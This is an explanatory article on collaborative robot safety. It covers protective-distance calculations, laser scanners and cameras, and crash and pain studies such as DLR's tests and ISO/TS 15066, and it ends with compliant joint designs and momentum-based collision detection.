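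In this example, a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 m per second. The robot needs 0.4 s and 0.2 m to brake, and the allowances total 0.2 m. The table compares a system that reacts in 0.1 s with one that needs 0.5 s to detect the person and react.

| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.80 m | 1.44 m |
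| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.30 m | 2.34 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 cm to the required separation, because the person and the robot are closing at 2.6 m per second. The floor area grows with the square of that distance. A circle with a radius of 1.30 m covers 5.3 m², and one with a radius of 2.34 m covers 17.2 m². In a crowded factory, the slower system would stop the robot far more often, even with the same arm and brakes.

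Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's maximum speed at a given distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that reacts in 0.15 s and brakes at 2.5 m per second squared, with a person approaching at 1.6 m per second and an allowance of 0.25 m. With those values, the robot may move at up to 1.4 m per second when the person is 2 m away and 0.56 m per second at 1 m, and it must be stationary at about half a metre.

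This calculation assumes that the person is always walking straight at the robot. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, Parma and colleagues found that a controller using this calculation averaged 15% of the planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. A controller that used the person's measured movement and could steer the arm off its path completed 994 laps, though the arm often strayed far from that path.

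### A test with a mannequin

Szabo and colleagues built a working system and measured its delays. They drove the robot past a light beam that responded in 0.3 ms and recorded where the arm stopped from different speeds. The distance a robot covers while reacting is proportional to its speed, and its braking distance rises with the square of the speed, so they could separate the two by fitting a curve to the stopping points. The robot took 0.11 s to react and then slowed at 5 m per second squared. It needed about 26 mm to stop from 0.2 m per second and 628 mm from 2 m per second.

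Laser tracking of the person added another 0.25 s of delay. The team had not tried to speed up the data links, and said the delays were too long for a real application.

In the trials, researchers pushed a mannequin on a wheeled platform towards the robot while the robot ran back and forth over about 2 m. The protective distance was 2.15 m for a robot speed of 0.5 m per second, an assumed human speed of 2 m per second, a reaction time of 0.41 s and 0.9 m of allowances. The robot stopped in time when it ran at 0.5 and 1 m per second, but at 2 m per second it was still moving when the mannequin reached the distance that counted as contact.

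The team suggested that uncertainty about the mannequin's position might explain the failure. Another possible cause is their formula, which as printed contains the braking time and distance for a robot moving at 0.5 m per second. At 2 m per second, with the same deceleration, the robot needs 40 cm to brake instead of 2.5 cm, so if the team kept those values for the faster trials, the system would have triggered the stop too late. The printed formula also leaves out the 25 cm they had allowed around the robot itself.

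### Scanners and cameras

In 1987 OSHA did not yet trust laser detectors to protect people from robots. Two decades later, Brian McMorris of the sensor maker SICK told Assembly magazine that collaborative robots would need safety laser scanners or safety vision systems to monitor the workspace continually, in two or three dimensions.

A safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light with a rotating mirror and times the reflections. The direction and delay of each reflection give the position of the object that caused it, so the scanner measures a flat slice of its surroundings many times a second. An engineer draws a protective field within that slice, and any object that enters the field triggers a protective stop. Many scanners also have a larger warning field, which can slow the robot first.

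The slice is usually at leg height. A typical resolution is 70 mm, so the scanner has to detect a cylinder 70 mm wide, about the size of a leg, anywhere in the protective field. A lower slice needs finer resolution because ankles are thinner than calves, and a higher one leaves more room to crawl underneath. NIST's scanners were about 0.4 m above the floor, one on each side of the robot's work area. The software grouped the reflections into legs and the legs into people. In Tech Briefs' *How Do Collaborative Robots Spot Human Operators*, NIST's Joe Falco explained that the safety standards leave the choice of sensor to the company that installs the robot.

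A scanner at leg height cannot detect a hand reaching towards the robot above the slice it scans, so the protective distance has to include the length of an arm. NIST's 0.9 m of allowances covered the area around the person. The 0.2 m in the worked example would suit only a sensor that detects hands and arms directly.

Certified scanners are built so that faults stop the robot. A scanner keeps two output signals on only while the field is clear and its self-checks pass. A cut cable or a power loss turns the signals off, as in a hard-wired gate circuit. The scanner also measures a reference target inside its housing and checks its front window for dirt. Heavy dust may therefore stop production, but the robot should not keep running when dust prevents the scanner from detecting people.

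Any solid object in the scanner's protective field stops the robot, whether it is a leg or a cardboard box. This causes unnecessary stops, but nobody has to show that the scanner can recognise a person, which is the difficult part of certifying a learned detector.

In the second half of the decade, the German company Pilz brought SafetyEYE to market, a system that monitored a volume rather than a single plane. Three cameras in one housing pointed down at the cell, and a computer calculated the distance to each point from the small differences between their images. Engineers could draw three-dimensional zones around the robot. Unlike a scanner at leg height, the cameras could detect an arm reaching across a table.

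Mounting cameras like these higher lets them cover more floor, but each pixel then covers a larger area, so a system that reliably detects a body may miss a hand. The cameras also need adequate light and an unobstructed view. SafetyEYE was certified for functions up to PL d and triggered a stop when its images became unreliable, for example because something had covered a lens or the cameras had shifted relative to reference marks on the floor. Processing the images takes time, which the formula converts into extra distance.

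More recent systems can report a person's position and speed, not just that someone has entered a zone. Parma and colleagues credit a 2022 technical specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, with bringing about certified real-time tracking of people. With such a sensor, a robot could keep working while a person walks away. Under the draft rules that Szabo and colleagues tested, the robot had to stay still until the person was beyond the protective distance, whichever way they were walking.

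### When the assumptions fail

The formula is only as reliable as the braking distance entered into it. A heavier workpiece, a worn brake or an outstretched arm can lengthen that distance. If the robot in the worked example brakes half as hard, it needs 0.8 s and 0.4 m to stop, and the protective distance grows from 1.30 m to 2.14 m. If the safety system still uses 1.30 m, a person can reach the robot while it is moving, even though every sensor has worked correctly.

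If a robot runs a fixed program, an engineer can measure its stopping distance at the fastest and most extended points of its path. A learned policy may reach poses and speeds that nobody tested, so the engineer has to use the longest stopping distance for any movement the safety controller permits. The formula still works, but the robot needs more space.

The person's speed is another assumption. Szabo and colleagues took 2 m per second as the worst case from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors, while Parma and colleagues used 1.6 m per second. Using 2 m per second would lengthen the 1.30 m in the example to 1.50 m. Such constants can rest on little evidence. OSHA also uses 1.6 m per second, as the speed of a worker's hand at a stamping press. In *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, Garnett, Davis and colleagues trace that figure to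 a 1935 study of five men.

If a person moves faster than assumed, the robot may not stop in time. For a child running at 3 m per second, the robot in the example needs a protective distance of 2.0 m. If the distance is set at 1.30 m, the child and the arm meet about a third of a second after detection, while the arm is still moving at roughly 0.4 m per second. That exceeds the 250 mm per second limit, even if the child's outstretched hands use up none of the allowances. A younger child crawling towards the robot might pass beneath the scanner's slice. A family cannot keep children out of its home and forbid running there, as a factory can.

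The method also assumes that the sensor can detect everyone. Suppose a tall shelf ends 0.8 m from the robot's path. A person stepping out from behind it is already inside the 1.30 m protective distance when the scanner first detects them. The robot would therefore have to slow to about 0.5 m per second whenever it passed that corner, even if nobody had been there all day. Alternatively, the factory could move the shelf or add a sensor that covers the area behind it.

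Szabo and colleagues noted that someone standing in front of a scanner can also hide another person's approach. They wrote software to map the areas hidden by fixed and moving objects, but had not yet connected it to the part of the system that stopped the robot. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes adding monitoring of hidden areas to the tracker. A cautious system would treat every hidden area as occupied, but in a crowded workspace the robot would then spend much of its time slowed or stopped.

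Moving equipment can create a blind spot. NIST's tracker first recorded the fixed objects in the cell, such as conveyor legs, and then ignored the areas where they stood. If someone moved an object without making a new recording, the tracker could miss a person walking through the space the object had occupied.

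## How hard can a robot hit a person without injury?

Speed and separation monitoring may not stop a robot in time, for example when someone steps out from behind a shelf. Power and force limiting allows contact between robots and people, whether by accident or as part of the job, but keeps the force and pressure below set limits. To choose those limits, engineers need to know how much force a robot applies when it hits someone and how much force a body can take without injury. In the early 2000s they had few measurements of either.

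### Crash tests with a light arm

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed a robot arm for physical contact with people. It weighed 14 kg, had a reach of 1.1 m and could carry roughly its own weight. In *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2007) describe tests of this arm at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. As far as they knew, nobody had tested a robot at such a centre before.

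The researchers fitted the arm with a blunt 1 kg impactor and drove it into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crash tests, at 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m/s. Only part of the arm's mass acts on the dummy in such a collision, because the sections near the base hardly move. This part, called the reflected mass, depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact, and was about 4 kg in these tests.

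The main measure was the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which car makers use to estimate the risk of brain injury. It combines how hard the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

The duration is in seconds and the acceleration in g, the acceleration of free fall. Analysts apply the formula to every interval of up to 36 milliseconds and keep the highest result. An average of 100 g for 10 milliseconds gives a HIC of 1,000, which corresponds to about a 20% chance of a serious injury. At 650 the chance is about 5%.

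Robots score low because they are slow compared with cars. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m per second, five times the light arm's speed. Changing a head's speed by 2 m per second in 10 milliseconds takes an acceleration of about 20 g, which gives a HIC of about 19. In simulations of the arm, Haddadin and colleagues obtained a HIC of about 29. All their measurements on the dummy's head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band used by Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme.

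Earlier estimates of injury risk were much higher because of a unit error. Bicchi and Tonietti, and separately Zinn and colleagues, introduced the HIC to robotics in 2004, but they entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. One g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and the formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so the error multiplied the result by about 300. Haddadin and colleagues published the first correction in 2007, and Bicchi's group published its own in 2008.

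The DLR team then let the arm hit a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m per second, its top speed, and in the head at up to 1.5 m per second. The researchers had programmed the arm to continue along its path after the collision, but the volunteer was not injured. Haddadin and colleagues presented the experiment as the ultimate proof that blunt impacts from this arm carry a very low risk. However, a test on one person can't show how an older or smaller person would fare.

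### Heavier robots

*The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2008) examined whether a heavier robot would do more harm at the same speed. It compared the light arm with three KUKA robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg. Certified crash tests were expensive, so the KUKA robots hit a simpler mechanical head that reproduced the dummy's readings.

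The two largest robots produced almost the same HIC at the same speed, although their reflected masses were 67 and 1,870 kg. The 54 kg robot had an even lower HIC than the light arm, because its tool sat on a breakaway mount and only 1.4 kg was involved in the impact. At 3.7 m per second, the largest robot reached a HIC of 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of a serious injury.

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2009), in *The “DLR Crash Report”*, repeated the tests with a certified dummy and confirmed the result for the head. They also looked at the neck, because a heavy robot keeps pushing the head after the first blow while the body lags behind. They found no significant neck injury at speeds up to 2 m per second, but above 4 m per second the neck forces reached the most dangerous band.

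The chest results surprised Haddadin and colleagues. An impact on the head lasted about 5 milliseconds, but one on the chest lasted more than 150, because the chest is softer and the heavy trunk's inertia held it in place while the robot pressed in. At slightly over 4 m per second, the two largest robots compressed the chest by an amount the researchers call potentially lethal, even though the dummy was free to move. At 2 m per second, the largest robot only just crossed from the "very low" injury band into "low".

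These results suggest that a blunt blow at 2 m per second is unlikely to cause life-threatening injury to someone with room to move, but the tests did not cover what happens if the blow knocks the person over. The HIC is also the wrong measure for most robot accidents. It was developed to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones, and a blow can break a cheekbone or jaw without accelerating the head much. Haddadin and colleagues therefore turned from acceleration to force.

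### Calculating the peak force

The force of a blunt impact can be estimated by treating the head and the robot as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the skin and bone at the point of contact. It is most compressed at the moment when the head and the robot are moving at the same speed. By then it has absorbed an energy of ½Mv², where v is the impact speed and M is the combined mass:

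M = (head mass × reflected mass) / (head mass + reflected mass)

A spring of stiffness K that is compressed by a distance x stores ½Kx² and pushes back with a force of Kx. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v × √(M × K)

The upper jaw is one of the weaker bones in the face. Haddadin and colleagues give its stiffness as about 100,000 N per metre and the force that breaks it as 660 N. If a robot with a reflected mass of 4 kg hits a 4 kg head, the effective mass in the collision is 2 kg. The peak force is then about 450 N at 1 m per second and 890 N at 2 m per second, and the bone would break at any speed above about 1.5 m per second.

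Extra robot mass soon adds little force, because the combined mass in the formula can never exceed the mass of the head. An infinitely heavy robot would raise the force on the jaw at 1 m per second from 450 N to only 630 N. A reflected mass of 17 kg already produces 90% of that maximum. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by a huge robot at 2 m per second (7.2 km per hour) to running into a wall at the same speed.

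The effect of speed does not level off in the same way. In simulations with heavy robots, Haddadin and colleagues found that an impact at 0.5 to 1.0 m per second was enough to break any of the facial and skull bones they studied except the forehead, which could withstand about 2 m per second.

These thresholds are uncertain because the data come from experiments on cadavers and vary widely. Haddadin and colleagues chose the highest stiffness values they could find, which exaggerates the force. Their model predicts a forehead fracture at an impact energy of 10 joules, whereas cadaver skulls in drop tests usually survived impacts below 50 joules. They estimated that their limits were too cautious by a factor of about two. But they also cite a study with forehead fractures at 37 joules, and another in which a smaller contact area lowered the breaking force to between 2,000 and 3,000 N.

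### When the person cannot move away

All of this assumes that the head is free to move. If it is against a wall, it can't be pushed out of the way, and the bone has to absorb all of the robot's energy. The robot's full reflected mass then replaces the combined mass in the formula:

F = v × √(reflected mass × K)

This force keeps growing with the robot's mass. The table applies both formulas to the upper jaw at 2 m per second. The last column gives the forces from simulations by Haddadin and colleagues in which each robot braked as hard as it could after contact.

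| Robot | Reflected mass | Free head, formula | Clamped head, formula | Clamped head, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kg light arm | 4 kg | 0.9 kN | 1.3 kN | 1.2 kN |
| 54 kg KUKA | 12 kg | 1.1 kN | 2.2 kN | 2.2 kN |
| 235 kg KUKA | 67 kg | 1.2 kN | 5.2 kN | 5.1 kN |
| 2,350 kg KUKA | 1,870 kg | 1.3 kN | 27.3 kN | 23.6 kN |

The largest robot produces about 1.4 times the force of the light arm when the head is free to move, and about 20 times the force when the head is clamped. The simple formula closely matches the simulations except for the largest robot, which takes longer to stop, so its brakes have more time to slow it.

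Every robot in the table would break the jaw, which fails at 0.66 kN. The larger forces would never build up, because the bone would break first. The robot would then meet much less resistance and could go on to cause worse injuries. Haddadin and colleagues gave a safe speed for only one of the four robots, the light arm. At 1 m per second it pressed with 0.6 kN, just under the breaking force.

The results for a clamped chest follow the same pattern. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2007), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger simulated impacts at 2 m per second. The light arm compressed the chest by 14 mm, which they rated as no injury. The 235 kg robot compressed it by about 66 mm, a moderate injury on their scale. The largest robot compressed it by 228 mm, roughly the full depth of an adult's chest, which they rated as fatal. Whether that robot stopped with its brakes or its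 motors made little difference.

Even partial trapping puts a person at greater risk. In the 2009 tests, a low barrier kept the dummy's trunk from moving back freely when the robot hit its head. Raising the barrier from 80 to 160 mm almost doubled the compression force on the neck, from 670 to 1,296 N.

A heavy robot that would only bruise someone in an open space could kill the same person by clamping them against a wall. Clamping therefore matters more than a collision in open space when engineers set limits, and it is how most people in the accident records were hurt.

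### The nearly straight arm

Even a light, slow robot arm can be dangerous when its elbow is almost straight, because the arm pushes much harder along its length as it straightens. People can support more weight on nearly straight legs than in a deep squat for the same reason.

Take an arm with two 0.5 m links and an elbow motor that delivers 100 newton-metres of torque. If the elbow bends by an angle β from straight, the force along the line from shoulder to hand is

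F = torque / (link length × sin(β/2)).

The arm pushes with about 280 N at 90° and about 1,150 N at 20°, where the hand still has 15 mm to travel before the arm is straight. The upper jaw in the earlier example reaches its breaking force after 6.6 mm of compression, so an arm at 20° could break it. Once the hand has less than 6.6 mm left to travel, the arm can't break the jaw because it straightens before compressing the bone far enough.

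Haddadin and colleagues calculated that the danger from DLR's light arm began 27 cm before full reach. The HIC does not reflect this danger, because the head hardly accelerates. In theory, software that detects unexpected contact could shrink the danger zone to about 2 cm.

The measured forces were below the theoretical maximum. In 2009 the team placed the dummy between the light arm and a fixed support, then drove the arm through its straight position. The chest compressed by at most 12 mm, and both the chest and the head stayed within their tolerances. In some positions the arm overloaded its joints and triggered a safety stop. Even so, the chest compression was more than twice what the same arm had caused in free impacts at much higher speed.

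### Sharp tools

The first crash tests excluded sharp edges, but many robots carry tools. In 2007, Haddadin and colleagues collected injury thresholds from forensic medicine. On average, a knife penetrated bare skin at 76.5 N and three layers of ordinary clothing at 173.2 N. The 2006 robot standard allowed a static force of 150 N, so a robot holding a knife could pierce bare skin with about half the permitted force.

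For blunter objects, the energy per area of skin matters more. The same review gives 2.52 joules per square centimetre as the level above which tissue is damaged, though bruises appear at lower levels. A reflected mass of 4 kg moving at 2 m per second carries 8 joules. If 3 cm² of skin absorbed all of that energy, it would receive about 2.7 joules per square centimetre, which is above the damage level.

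The team then tested the light arm on pig tissue, as reported in *Safety analysis for a human-friendly manipulator* (2010). *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, by Park, Haddadin and colleagues, says these experiments covered stabs and cuts. Park and colleagues also modelled how the shape of a robot's surface affects stress in the skin over the skull. Small, tightly curved surfaces caused the highest stress, but rounding them beyond a radius of about 10 cm reduced it little further. Soft padding reduced the stress only if it was thick enough not to be squashed flat.

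Limiting a robot's force is therefore not enough to make a sharp tool safe. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. The penetration figures suggest that it isn't, unless something else keeps people away from the blade.

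### Injury or pain?

Haddadin and colleagues objected to the 2006 limits of 250 mm per second, 80 W and 150 N because the limits had no basis in biomechanics. They estimated that the force and speed limits were more than ten times too strict for blunt impacts. For comparison, a falling head reaches 250 mm per second after about 3 mm.

Their own figures support this for the forehead, but not for the weaker bones of the face. The upper jaw breaks at 660 N, a little over four times the force limit. A heavy robot can break facial bones at 0.5 m per second, only twice the speed limit. The researchers also acknowledged that the speed limit was meant to help people avoid contact, and that some tools would need stricter limits than those in the standard.

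The standards committees agreed that limits should come from measurements on the human body, but they chose a threshold much lower than the one for broken bones. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives the reasoning of the German accident insurers, whose research institute developed the first proposals. Collisions are always possible when people and robots work together, so any strain on the body has to be low and tolerable. The insurers considered two thresholds: the point at which pressure becomes painful, and the point at which slight injuries such as swelling or a small bruise appear.

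There are good reasons to base the limit on pain rather than injury. A worker who shares a bench with a robot may be bumped many times a year, and few people would accept a job in which each bump left a bruise. Researchers can also measure the onset of pain in living volunteers, but must estimate fracture limits from cadavers. However, pain is subjective, and Park and colleagues note that it has no direct relation to injury.

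### The pain study behind ISO/TS 15066

The University of Mainz tested 100 volunteers at 29 points on the body with a device that slowly pressed a small metal probe against the skin. According to Behrens and Pliske, who later used the same device, an operator turned a hand crank to increase the force while the volunteer held a switch (*Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2019). At the first slight pain, the volunteer pressed the switch further and the probe sprang back.

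ISO used the results in TS 15066, which sets separate limits for pressure and force. The pressure limit protects against edges and corners. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 5 N per cm² when spread over 10 cm², but 200 N per cm² on an edge of 0.25 cm². The force limit protects deeper tissue from broad or padded surfaces that press hard without hurting the skin.

According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the pressure limits come from the Mainz study, while the force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to be too low to cause even minor injury. The specification has separate limits for clamping, which ISO calls quasi-static contact, and for free impact, or transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. Most limits for free impact are twice those for clamping. The table gives some examples.

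| Body part | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Impact pressure (N/cm²) | Impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 110 | 65 | no value | no value |
| Middle of forehead | 130 | 130 | no value | no value |
| Chest (breastbone) | 120 | 140 | 240 | 280 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 280 | 220 |
| Back of the dominant hand | 200 | 140 | 400 | 280 |

The limit for the face is about a tenth of the force that breaks the upper jaw. The head has no higher limit for impacts, and DGUV says the workplace layout should prevent any contact with it. Where that is impossible, the robot must still never touch the eyes or larynx.

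The pressure limits are less protective than the phrase "onset of pain" suggests. They are set at the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so a contact exactly at the limit would cause at least slight pain to most of the people tested.

### Testing a robot against the limits

Engineers test a robot by letting it hit or squeeze a measuring device with a spring and a rubber layer that imitates soft tissue. DGUV recommends a spring stiffness of 25 N per mm for the chest, 75 for the hand or face and 150 for the forehead. Engineers fix the device in place even when it represents a free impact, so that the results are repeatable.

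The clamping formula gives a rough estimate of the speeds these limits allow. With the chest spring and no rubber layer, a reflected mass of 4 kg produces 316 N at 1 m per second, so it can move at up to 0.89 m per second before it exceeds the chest's impact limit of 280 N. A reflected mass of 67 kg, like that of the 235 kg KUKA robot, would have to stay below 0.22 m per second. The new limits let a light arm move more than three times as fast as the 2006 speed limit did, but hold a heavier robot below that speed.

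The limiting case is usually a hand or forearm trapped against an edge. DGUV reports that whether a system passes usually depends on the pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces. If the system fails, the engineer can slow the robot, round off the edge or add padding. Large, angular or heavy workpieces are generally unsuitable for this kind of collaboration.

### Newer tests on volunteers

The force limits were always provisional because there was too little evidence on impacts. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a research institute in Magdeburg, Germany, searched the literature but found only a few suitable studies and concluded that they could not supply the missing limits. It therefore ran its own tests between 2015 and 2019, which Behrens and Pliske describe.

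For impacts, the researchers released a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg from gradually increasing heights, up to a speed of 1.25 m per second, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. Altogether, the studies produced about 29,000 results.

Behrens and Pliske found, as expected, that pain began at a higher force when the contact was shorter or spread over a larger area. But the difference between clamping and impact varied across the body. Their proposed impact limit was only 1.2 times the clamping limit for the breastbone, but up to 2.8 times for the last joint of the forefinger. ISO/TS 15066 sets the impact limit at twice the clamping limit for both, which by these figures is too generous for the breastbone and too strict for the forefinger. They proposed an impact limit of 110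 N for the breastbone, less than half the existing 280 N, and 320 N for the back of the dominant hand, slightly more than the existing limit.

They also repeated part of the Mainz study and found that pain began at much lower pressures. They proposed clamping limits of 30 N per cm² for the jaw muscle, compared with 110 in the specification, and 70 for the palm, compared with 260. They wrote that they did not believe the Mainz figures represented people's actual pain thresholds.

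It isn't clear which study is right. Behrens and Pliske tested only 11 people in this part of their work, and their pressure sensor did not cover the whole probe, so they had to estimate some of the readings. But they cite a 2019 South Korean study with similar results. The forces at which pain began differed much less between the two laboratories than the pressures did. This suggests that the volunteers were similar and that the laboratories measured or processed pressure differently.

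The Magdeburg volunteers were healthy adults of working age. Doctors excluded anyone with a condition that might put them at risk, and ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness. The proposed neck limits are estimates based on the jaw. Children and frail people would need separate limits.

DGUV has since used the pendulum data to work out how different parts of the body deform under a blow, and its institute has built a measuring device that behaves more like human tissue than a simple spring does. A draft described in ISO's *Safety of machinery* extends contact limits to machinery in general. It covers the body up to the shoulders and includes sliding contacts as well as impacts and clamping. For the mildest class of impacts, it allows 0.18 joules per square centimetre, about one fourteenth of the tissue-damage threshold that Haddadin and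 colleagues cited.

### The limits in the 2025 standard

In 2016, ISO said it expected the values to change in later editions, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, it kept them unchanged when it moved them into ISO 10218-2:2025. The table of limits is in an informative annex, so it is formally guidance, but the main text refers to it and requires force and pressure measurements. The standard also adds a risk assessment specifically for contact with the head or face.

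The company that installs the robot must now tell the user which limits apply, which surfaces may touch a person and what the effective masses are. When the robot runs a fixed program, an engineer can work out where the arm might hit or trap someone and measure those few places. DGUV calls for new measurements when the program or the parts change.

A learned policy can change all of these conditions without anyone editing a program. The robot may approach from a direction in which its arm has a higher reflected mass, straighten its elbow near a wall or pick up an object with a sharper edge. Even if every contact an engineer measures is within the limits, the robot could later make a worse one.

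## How can an arm be built to limit its force?

Designers in the 2000s tried two ways to keep the force of a collision below a limit. Some changed the mechanics, using lighter links, padding and springs in the joints, so that the arm would hit less hard even if its software failed. Others added sensors and software to detect a collision and react to it. Crash tests then showed that if an arm was already light and slightly flexible, neither softer joints nor faster software could reduce the force of a quick blow to the head.

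### Lighter links and padding

Much of the mass a person feels in a collision can come from the motors. Small electric motors turn fast but weakly, so robots use gears to trade speed for torque, or turning force. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, the motor's rotor resists a change in the joint's speed 10,000 times as strongly as it would without gears. Stanford's *Human Friendly Robot Design* warns that this added inertia can cause severe injury in an unexpected collision. Antonio Bicchi and Giovanni Tonietti of the University of Pisa described a light arm in their laboratory in which the rotor contributed 1.2 kg to the effective mass and the link only 0.1 kg.

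DLR reduced the weight of the whole arm. *The DLR Lightweight Robot*, by Albu-Schäffer, Haddadin and colleagues, describes its carbon-fibre links and lightweight gears and motors. The arm can therefore lift its own weight, whereas a typical industrial robot can lift only a tenth of its weight or less.

Padding can reduce the force of a blow more than making the arm lighter does. In the previous section's example of a 4 kg reflected mass hitting the upper jaw at 2 m per second, the peak force is about 890 N. Halving the reflected mass lowers the force to 730 N, but padding a tenth as stiff as the jaw lowers it to 270 N. The padding has to compress by 27 mm to do this, so a thin rubber skin would not be enough.

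### Springs in the joints

A spring between the motor and the link keeps most of the rotor's mass out of the first moment of a collision. The link slows as soon as it hits someone, while the rotor keeps turning and winds up the spring. In 2004, Bicchi and Tonietti estimated the effective mass as

effective mass = link mass + rotor mass × K / (K + 3,000)

K is the stiffness of the joint in newtons per metre, and the value of 3,000 was fitted to simulations of the arm. The effective mass is 1.3 kg with a rigid joint, 0.7 kg when K is 3,000 and 0.2 kg when K is 300. An even softer spring would reduce the effective mass only slightly, because the link's own mass remains.

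Springs also make an arm slower to respond and let it oscillate around its target. To measure this drawback, Bicchi and Tonietti calculated how quickly a joint could move between two positions if the HIC of a collision at any moment had to stay below a chosen limit. A joint of intermediate stiffness was fastest, because a very stiff joint had to keep its speed down and a very soft one responded slowly.

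Zinn and colleagues at Stanford, also in 2004, tried to recover the lost performance by putting two motors on each joint. A large motor acts through a spring and supplies the large, slow forces, such as those needed to hold up a load. A small motor connects directly to the joint and makes quick corrections. In a collision, the spring separates the large motor's rotor from the link, and the small motor's rotor adds little mass. Stanford describes the result as both safe and powerful.

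Bicchi and Tonietti proposed changing the stiffness during the movement instead. The joint is stiff while the arm starts and stops, and soft while it moves fast. Their three-jointed arm used pairs of air muscles that pulled against each other like the biceps and triceps. Each muscle was an inflatable tube inside braided cords. Raising the pressure in one muscle turned the joint, and raising it in both made the joint stiffer. Varying the pressure from 0.5 to 4.5 bar changed the stiffness by up to a factor of nine. However, the muscles responded slowly and needed a supply of compressed air.

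In their calculations, a variable-stiffness joint was faster than the two-motor design if its stiffness could vary by at least 50% above and below a middle value. They acknowledged that a real mechanism would probably do somewhat worse, because it could not change stiffness instantly.

In *Safe and Fast Actuators for Machines Interacting with Humans*, Bicchi, Tonietti and Schiavi set out the principle that mechanical parts should provide safety and software should only recover performance. An ordinary spring fits this principle because it works even if the computer crashes. A variable-stiffness joint fits it less fully because a fault could leave the joint stiff while the arm is moving fast.

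The unit error described in the previous section also affected these calculations. Bicchi and Tonietti calculated that a collision with their example arm, with a rigid joint and a rubber cover, would have a HIC of 100 at about 2 m per second. In the correct units, the same collision has a HIC of about 0.3, and the arm would have to move at nearly 20 m per second to reach 100. The risk of brain injury that the springs were meant to reduce was therefore much smaller than the designers had thought.

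### Torque sensors in every joint

DLR's arm has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints. Strain gauges, which measure tiny deformations, sit on the flexible part of the gear and register the torque that reaches the link. Friction in the gears can keep a light touch from affecting the motor, but these sensors can still measure it. According to Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, the sensors' error is below 0.5%, and a processor in each joint adjusts the motor 3,000 times a second.

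With these measurements, software can make the arm behave as if it had springs. The farther someone pushes the arm from its target, the harder the motors push back, and an engineer can change the stiffness by changing a number. The software can also make the motors support only the arm's own weight, so that a person can easily move it aside. But a software spring acts only after the sensors and motors have responded, while a metal spring gives way immediately.

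### How the collision detector works

*Collision Detection and Safe Reaction with the DLR-III Lightweight Manipulator Arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006) presented a collision detector that uses only the robot's internal sensors. It compares the arm's expected momentum with its actual momentum. For a single joint, momentum is inertia multiplied by speed of rotation. A person's push changes the momentum in a way that the joint torques and gravity would not.

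Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Collision Detection and Reaction*, describe the 2008 version, which ran on a control cycle of one millisecond. In each cycle, the computer does the following:

1. It reads the position and torque of every joint and works out the speeds.
2. It calculates each joint's actual momentum from the speeds and a model of the arm's mass.
3. It calculates the expected momentum by adding up the effects of the measured torques, gravity, the movement of the other joints and any outside torque it has already estimated.
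4. It multiplies the difference by a constant to update its estimate of the outside torque.
5. If the estimate for any joint exceeds a threshold, it signals a collision.

The fourth step is

r = K × (actual momentum − expected momentum)

where r is the estimated outside torque and K, in this equation, sets how quickly the estimate follows the real torque. Suppose K is 100 per second, a joint can produce at most 100 newton-metres, and a person suddenly applies 20. With a threshold of 10% of the joint's maximum torque, the computer detects the contact after about 7 milliseconds. With a threshold of 3%, it needs less than 2. A larger K would also shorten the delay, but would let more sensor noise into the estimate.

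The DLR team started with a threshold of 10% and later lowered it to 3–5%. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, because the model never matches the arm exactly. If the arm picks up something heavier than the model assumes, for example, the extra weight looks like a person pushing down. The team halved the original threshold by filtering out slow changes, which removed much of the model's error. The filter also removed slow pushes, such as the arm gradually squeezing someone, so the unfiltered estimate had to run alongside it.

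Using momentum avoids calculating acceleration from position readings, a step that amplifies sensor noise. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, add that the method does not depend on how the software commands the arm. It can also help locate the contact. For instance, a push on the forearm usually produces outside torque in the shoulder and elbow but not in the wrist.

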